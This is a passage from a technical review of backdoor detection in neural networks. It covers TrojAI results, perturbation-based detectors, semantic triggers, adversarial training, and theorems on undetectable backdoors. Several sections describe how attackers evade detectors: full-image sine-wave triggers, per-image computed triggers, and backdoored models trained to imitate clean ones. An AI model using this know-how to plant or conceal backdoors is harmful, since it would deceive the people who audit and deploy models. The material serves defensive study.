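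TrojAI, the programme for which NIST built its test collections, provides a larger comparison. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents its final results. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were each misjudged by the best detectors of at least half the competing teams.

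The researchers attacked the traffic-sign networks of Round 11 with patches of several sizes to see whether clean models contain patterns that behave like triggers. They adjusted each patch by gradient descent to cause a consistent wrong answer, repeating this from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted triggers did.

Clean and backdoored networks were about equally easy to fool overall, though the backdoored ones were slightly harder to fool on average. But only backdoored networks had small patches that worked on more than 80% of images. Many of these patches exploited the backdoor. When the patch started from a class that the real trigger affected, 73% of the highly successful patches produced the same wrong class as the trigger. After the researchers removed patches that shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger,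 no remaining small patch on a sign worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's scores.

This conclusion does not hold for every network. Patches had success rates above 90% on half of Tao and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 networks. The Round 11 networks had adversarial training of varying strength, and their patches had to survive simulated rain, fog and changes of position, which makes natural triggers harder to find. Planted triggers tend to be more reliable than natural ones and to move images further past the boundary, so the geometry differs on average. But planted and natural triggers overlap in the size of the smallest successful patch, which is what an energy detector measures. The detector can show that a small perturbation is enough to reach some class, which is sufficient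 to call the model unsafe, but it can't show that someone planted a backdoor.

### Triggers that leave no small perturbation

An attacker can cause the opposite error by choosing a trigger that breaks the link between backdoors and small universal perturbations, most simply by spreading the trigger over the whole image. One published attack adds faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave with a peak of 20/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, the norms of these stripes compare with those of 10/255 noise as follows.

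| Norm | Sine wave, peak 20/255 | Noise of 10/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 153 | 120 |
| L2 | 3.07 | 2.17 |
| L∞ | 0.078 | 0.039 |

If the noise can fool a clean network, the upper limit that the stripes set on the backdoored network's energy is too high to expose the backdoor in any of the three norms. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that Neural Cleanse can miss blended and warped triggers.

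A defender can measure the size of a trigger differently. A colour filter alters every pixel, but it may need only a small change in the averages and spreads that describe an image's style. Tao and colleagues therefore measure some triggers in the space of a network's internal features, and later detectors such as FeatureRE and UNICORN also search there. The energy argument then holds for those triggers, but clean networks have natural backdoors in these spaces too. Tao and colleagues found that small changes, measured in an image's frequencies instead of its pixels, sent an average of 89.4% of images to one class across 20 clean networks. Searching more spaces can therefore catch more backdoors but also raise more false alarms. Warping may be an exception, because it rarely works on clean networks.

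Some backdoor attacks use a fixed rule to compute a new trigger pattern, and sometimes a new position, for each image. Each pattern may be small, but no single fixed perturbation has to reproduce their effect. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse missed all 15 networks with such a backdoor, while USB found them all. Those networks therefore had an unusually small fixed perturbation towards the target class. The attack does not guarantee that such a perturbation exists, so USB's success depended on a side effect of training.

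A backdoor tied to one source class can have a small trigger but works on few inputs. Suppose the white 3-by-3 square sends 97% of stop signs to "speed limit" in a ten-class network and has no effect on the other eight source classes. If the classes are equally common, its success rate over all inputs outside the target class is 0.97/9, or about 10.8%. Its attack difficulty is then 27/0.108, or about 250, compared with 27.8 for a trigger that works equally well on every source class.

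Testing each pair of classes separately brings the figure back to 27.8, but takes 90 searches instead of ten. It also makes clean networks look worse, because a perturbation that has to move only dogs to "cat" takes no more energy than one that moves every class, and usually less, since it can exploit whatever those two classes share. The detector therefore has to find the planted pair among many pairs that are naturally close.

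### Ordinary objects as triggers

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a kind of scene or object instead of an added pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises horses normally but also classifies pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. The attacker adds such pictures to the training data with the label "horse". An unaltered picture of fruit then triggers the backdoor. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of fruit would mean replacing most of it, so the backdoor gives no useful upper limit on the perturbation energy needed to make the network classify the cat as a horse.

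Berta and colleagues compare the suspect model with reference models. They imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer, orders a model from a training service and checks whether the service has added a backdoor. The authority chooses the training data and the training recipe, so it can train its own models for comparison. The test works like this:

1. Train 14 clean models and 14 models with semantic backdoors of the authority's own choosing.
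2. Feed the same images to the suspect model and to each clean model. For each image, compute the cosine distance between the two sets of logits, which is 0 if they point in the same direction.
3. Take the standard deviation of these distances over all images as the distance between the two models.
4. Take the median distance from the suspect to the clean models as its score, and call the suspect backdoored if the score exceeds the threshold that best separates the authority's own models.

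The researchers tested each of their 28 models against the other 27. They report a statistic that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result, and the table converts it to accuracy. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Networks | Comparison with reference models | K-Arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 4/255 | 100% | 50% |
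| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 | 100% | 46% |
| Imagenette, ordinary training | 93% | 50% |
| Imagenette, adversarial training at 4/255 | 100% | 50% |
| Imagenette, adversarial training at 8/255 | 93% | 50% |

K-Arm did little better than guessing, probably because it searches for small triggers. The data-free detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues classified every CIFAR-10 network as clean. Its highest score was 14.2, far below its threshold of 100.

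With only 28 models, a method that scores 100% could have a true accuracy of about 90%, and one that scores 93% could have a true accuracy of about 79%. The researchers also chose the distance measure after trying many combinations on most of these same models, which may make the method look better than it is. Its lead over K-Arm is too large for either the small sample or this choice to explain, but K-Arm had neither reference models nor the training recipe.

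A service that knows the test can train its backdoored model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. On a mixed set that included such models, the test was only 74% accurate with ordinary test images, even with 180 reference models. Accuracy rose to 86% when the researchers used images generated from the suspect model to strongly activate a class without resembling its training examples. On a set of face-recognition networks, however, the generated images were nearly useless, and accuracy was about 54%.

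The test takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model, although the authority can reuse its reference models. It does not suit someone who downloads a finished network whose training data are private. It can also flag a service that merely trained for less time than agreed, because any departure from the recipe can increase the distance.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes clean models harder to fool and also raises the energy of natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues examined five ImageNet networks trained against L2 perturbations of different sizes. When the training perturbations were small, they still found patches that worked on more than 70% of images. At the largest size, 5, the patch had to exceed their limit for a valid trigger, but the network's accuracy was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training. Protection against triggers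 that change an image's style was erratic, with success rates of 20% on the network trained at size 1 and 60% on the one trained at size 3.

Planted backdoors can survive adversarial training. Berta and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks this way with a semantic backdoor in every class, and the backdoors still worked on an average of 70% of their inputs.

Adversarial training could in principle widen the gap between clean and backdoored models. If a white 3-by-3 square still works as a trigger after adversarial training, it still limits the L1 energy to 27, while clean networks need more energy than before. But a tester usually does not know how strongly a network was adversarially trained. As described earlier, backdoors reduced the average distance to the boundary by 40% in NIST-Round0, and adversarial training increased it almost ninefold in a pair of ImageNet networks. If both effects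 applied to a clean network with a distance of 1, its distance would rise to about 5.3. A fixed threshold that flagged this backdoored version would also flag the original clean network.

Odyssey's detector did much worse on the adversarially trained networks of NIST-Round3 than on Round2, which Edraki and colleagues attribute partly to a change in the boundary's shape. But K-Arm and TRODO each did about as well on Round3 as on Round2. Adversarial training therefore does not remove every trace of a backdoor, though it may hide the one that Odyssey's detector uses.

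Combining detectors worked better still. Reese and colleagues fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. On held-out Round 3 networks, the forest's cross-entropy loss was 0.148, equivalent to typically giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Forests limited to one team's detectors had losses between 0.08 and 0.23 higher, so the teams' methods picked up partly different signs of a backdoor. Some of these signs may not involve energy, because some TrojAI teams analysed the networks' weights.

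Detectors also raised false alarms on clean networks with strong adversarial training. In Round 4, at least half of the teams misjudged six of the 144 clean networks, and these six tended to have the strongest adversarial training. Adversarial training was the only setting in which they differed significantly from the rest. Reese and colleagues found the same tendency in some other rounds but not in all. They do not claim that adversarial training caused the errors, and the detectors correctly judged many other clean networks with strong adversarial training. A detector that simply flagged low energy should make the opposite mistake and pass such networks too readily.

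These accuracies don't directly show whether the energy gap survives, because they also depend on thresholds, sample sizes and the search. Testing that directly would require matched clean and backdoored networks with the same training strength. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion, the family of methods that includes Neural Cleanse, was arguably the most successful approach over the whole programme, especially as models grew. They consider such methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible text triggers.

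### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better detector might fix the failures described so far, but it would not catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell certain backdoored networks from clean ones, even with access to every weight and all the training data. They also proved a weaker result, based on digital signatures, for testers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

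The stronger result has three conditions:

- **The network is simple.** It has a single hidden layer, and its clean weights come from a known random distribution. The tester's task is then to decide which of two distributions produced the weights.
- **A statistical problem is hard.** The proof for networks with ReLU units, the common kind, assumes that no efficient algorithm can detect a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates of high-dimensional random data. This problem is known as sparse PCA. Its difficulty follows from a widely held but unproven belief about finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a random graph.
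- **The tester has limited computing time.** "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. The tester's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, which says little about any one network of fixed size.

A search for low-energy perturbations is an efficient algorithm, so the theorem implies that it cannot tell backdoored networks from clean ones. The search must therefore either miss the trigger or find perturbations of equally low energy in clean networks. In the first case, a network could have a small trigger that a tester cannot find.

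Ordinary trained networks do not meet the first condition, because nobody knows the distribution of their weights. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues claimed to prove undetectability for modern image networks under the sparse PCA assumption, while Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, conjectured it. Eggen and colleagues object that Choudhary and colleagues' proof compares the backdoored network with a modified version of the clean one. The proof therefore leaves open whether a test could distinguish the backdoored network from the original clean network.

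### Removal without detection

Defenders do not need to find a backdoor if they can disable it by treating every model. The undetectability theorem is about telling two models apart, and it does not rule out such a treatment. Choudhary and colleagues draw this conclusion from their own result and point to recent theoretical work on removing backdoors without identifying them.

Tao and colleagues took a clean CIFAR-10 network that had natural backdoors and retrained it on images carrying triggers that their search kept generating, without first deciding whether anyone had tampered with the network. Retraining with patches reduced the success of patch triggers from 95.0% to 26.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Colour filters still worked on 35.9% of images, down from 47.6%, and composite triggers still worked on all of them. Retraining with feature-space triggers stopped the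 filters from working, but patches still worked on 82.1% of images. A defender who retrains the network still has to guess what kind of trigger to guard against, as does one who uses a detector.

Simpler treatments are less dependable. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on clean data) reduced the success of their backdoor in some networks, but not consistently. The loss of accuracy also affects every model, including those that never had a backdoor.

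A defender also cannot easily check that the treatment has worked. A test that reliably found the remains of a backdoor would also detect one, so for an undetectable backdoor the assurance would have to come from a proof about the treatment itself. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. The methods in their programme reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a treated model was free of backdoors.
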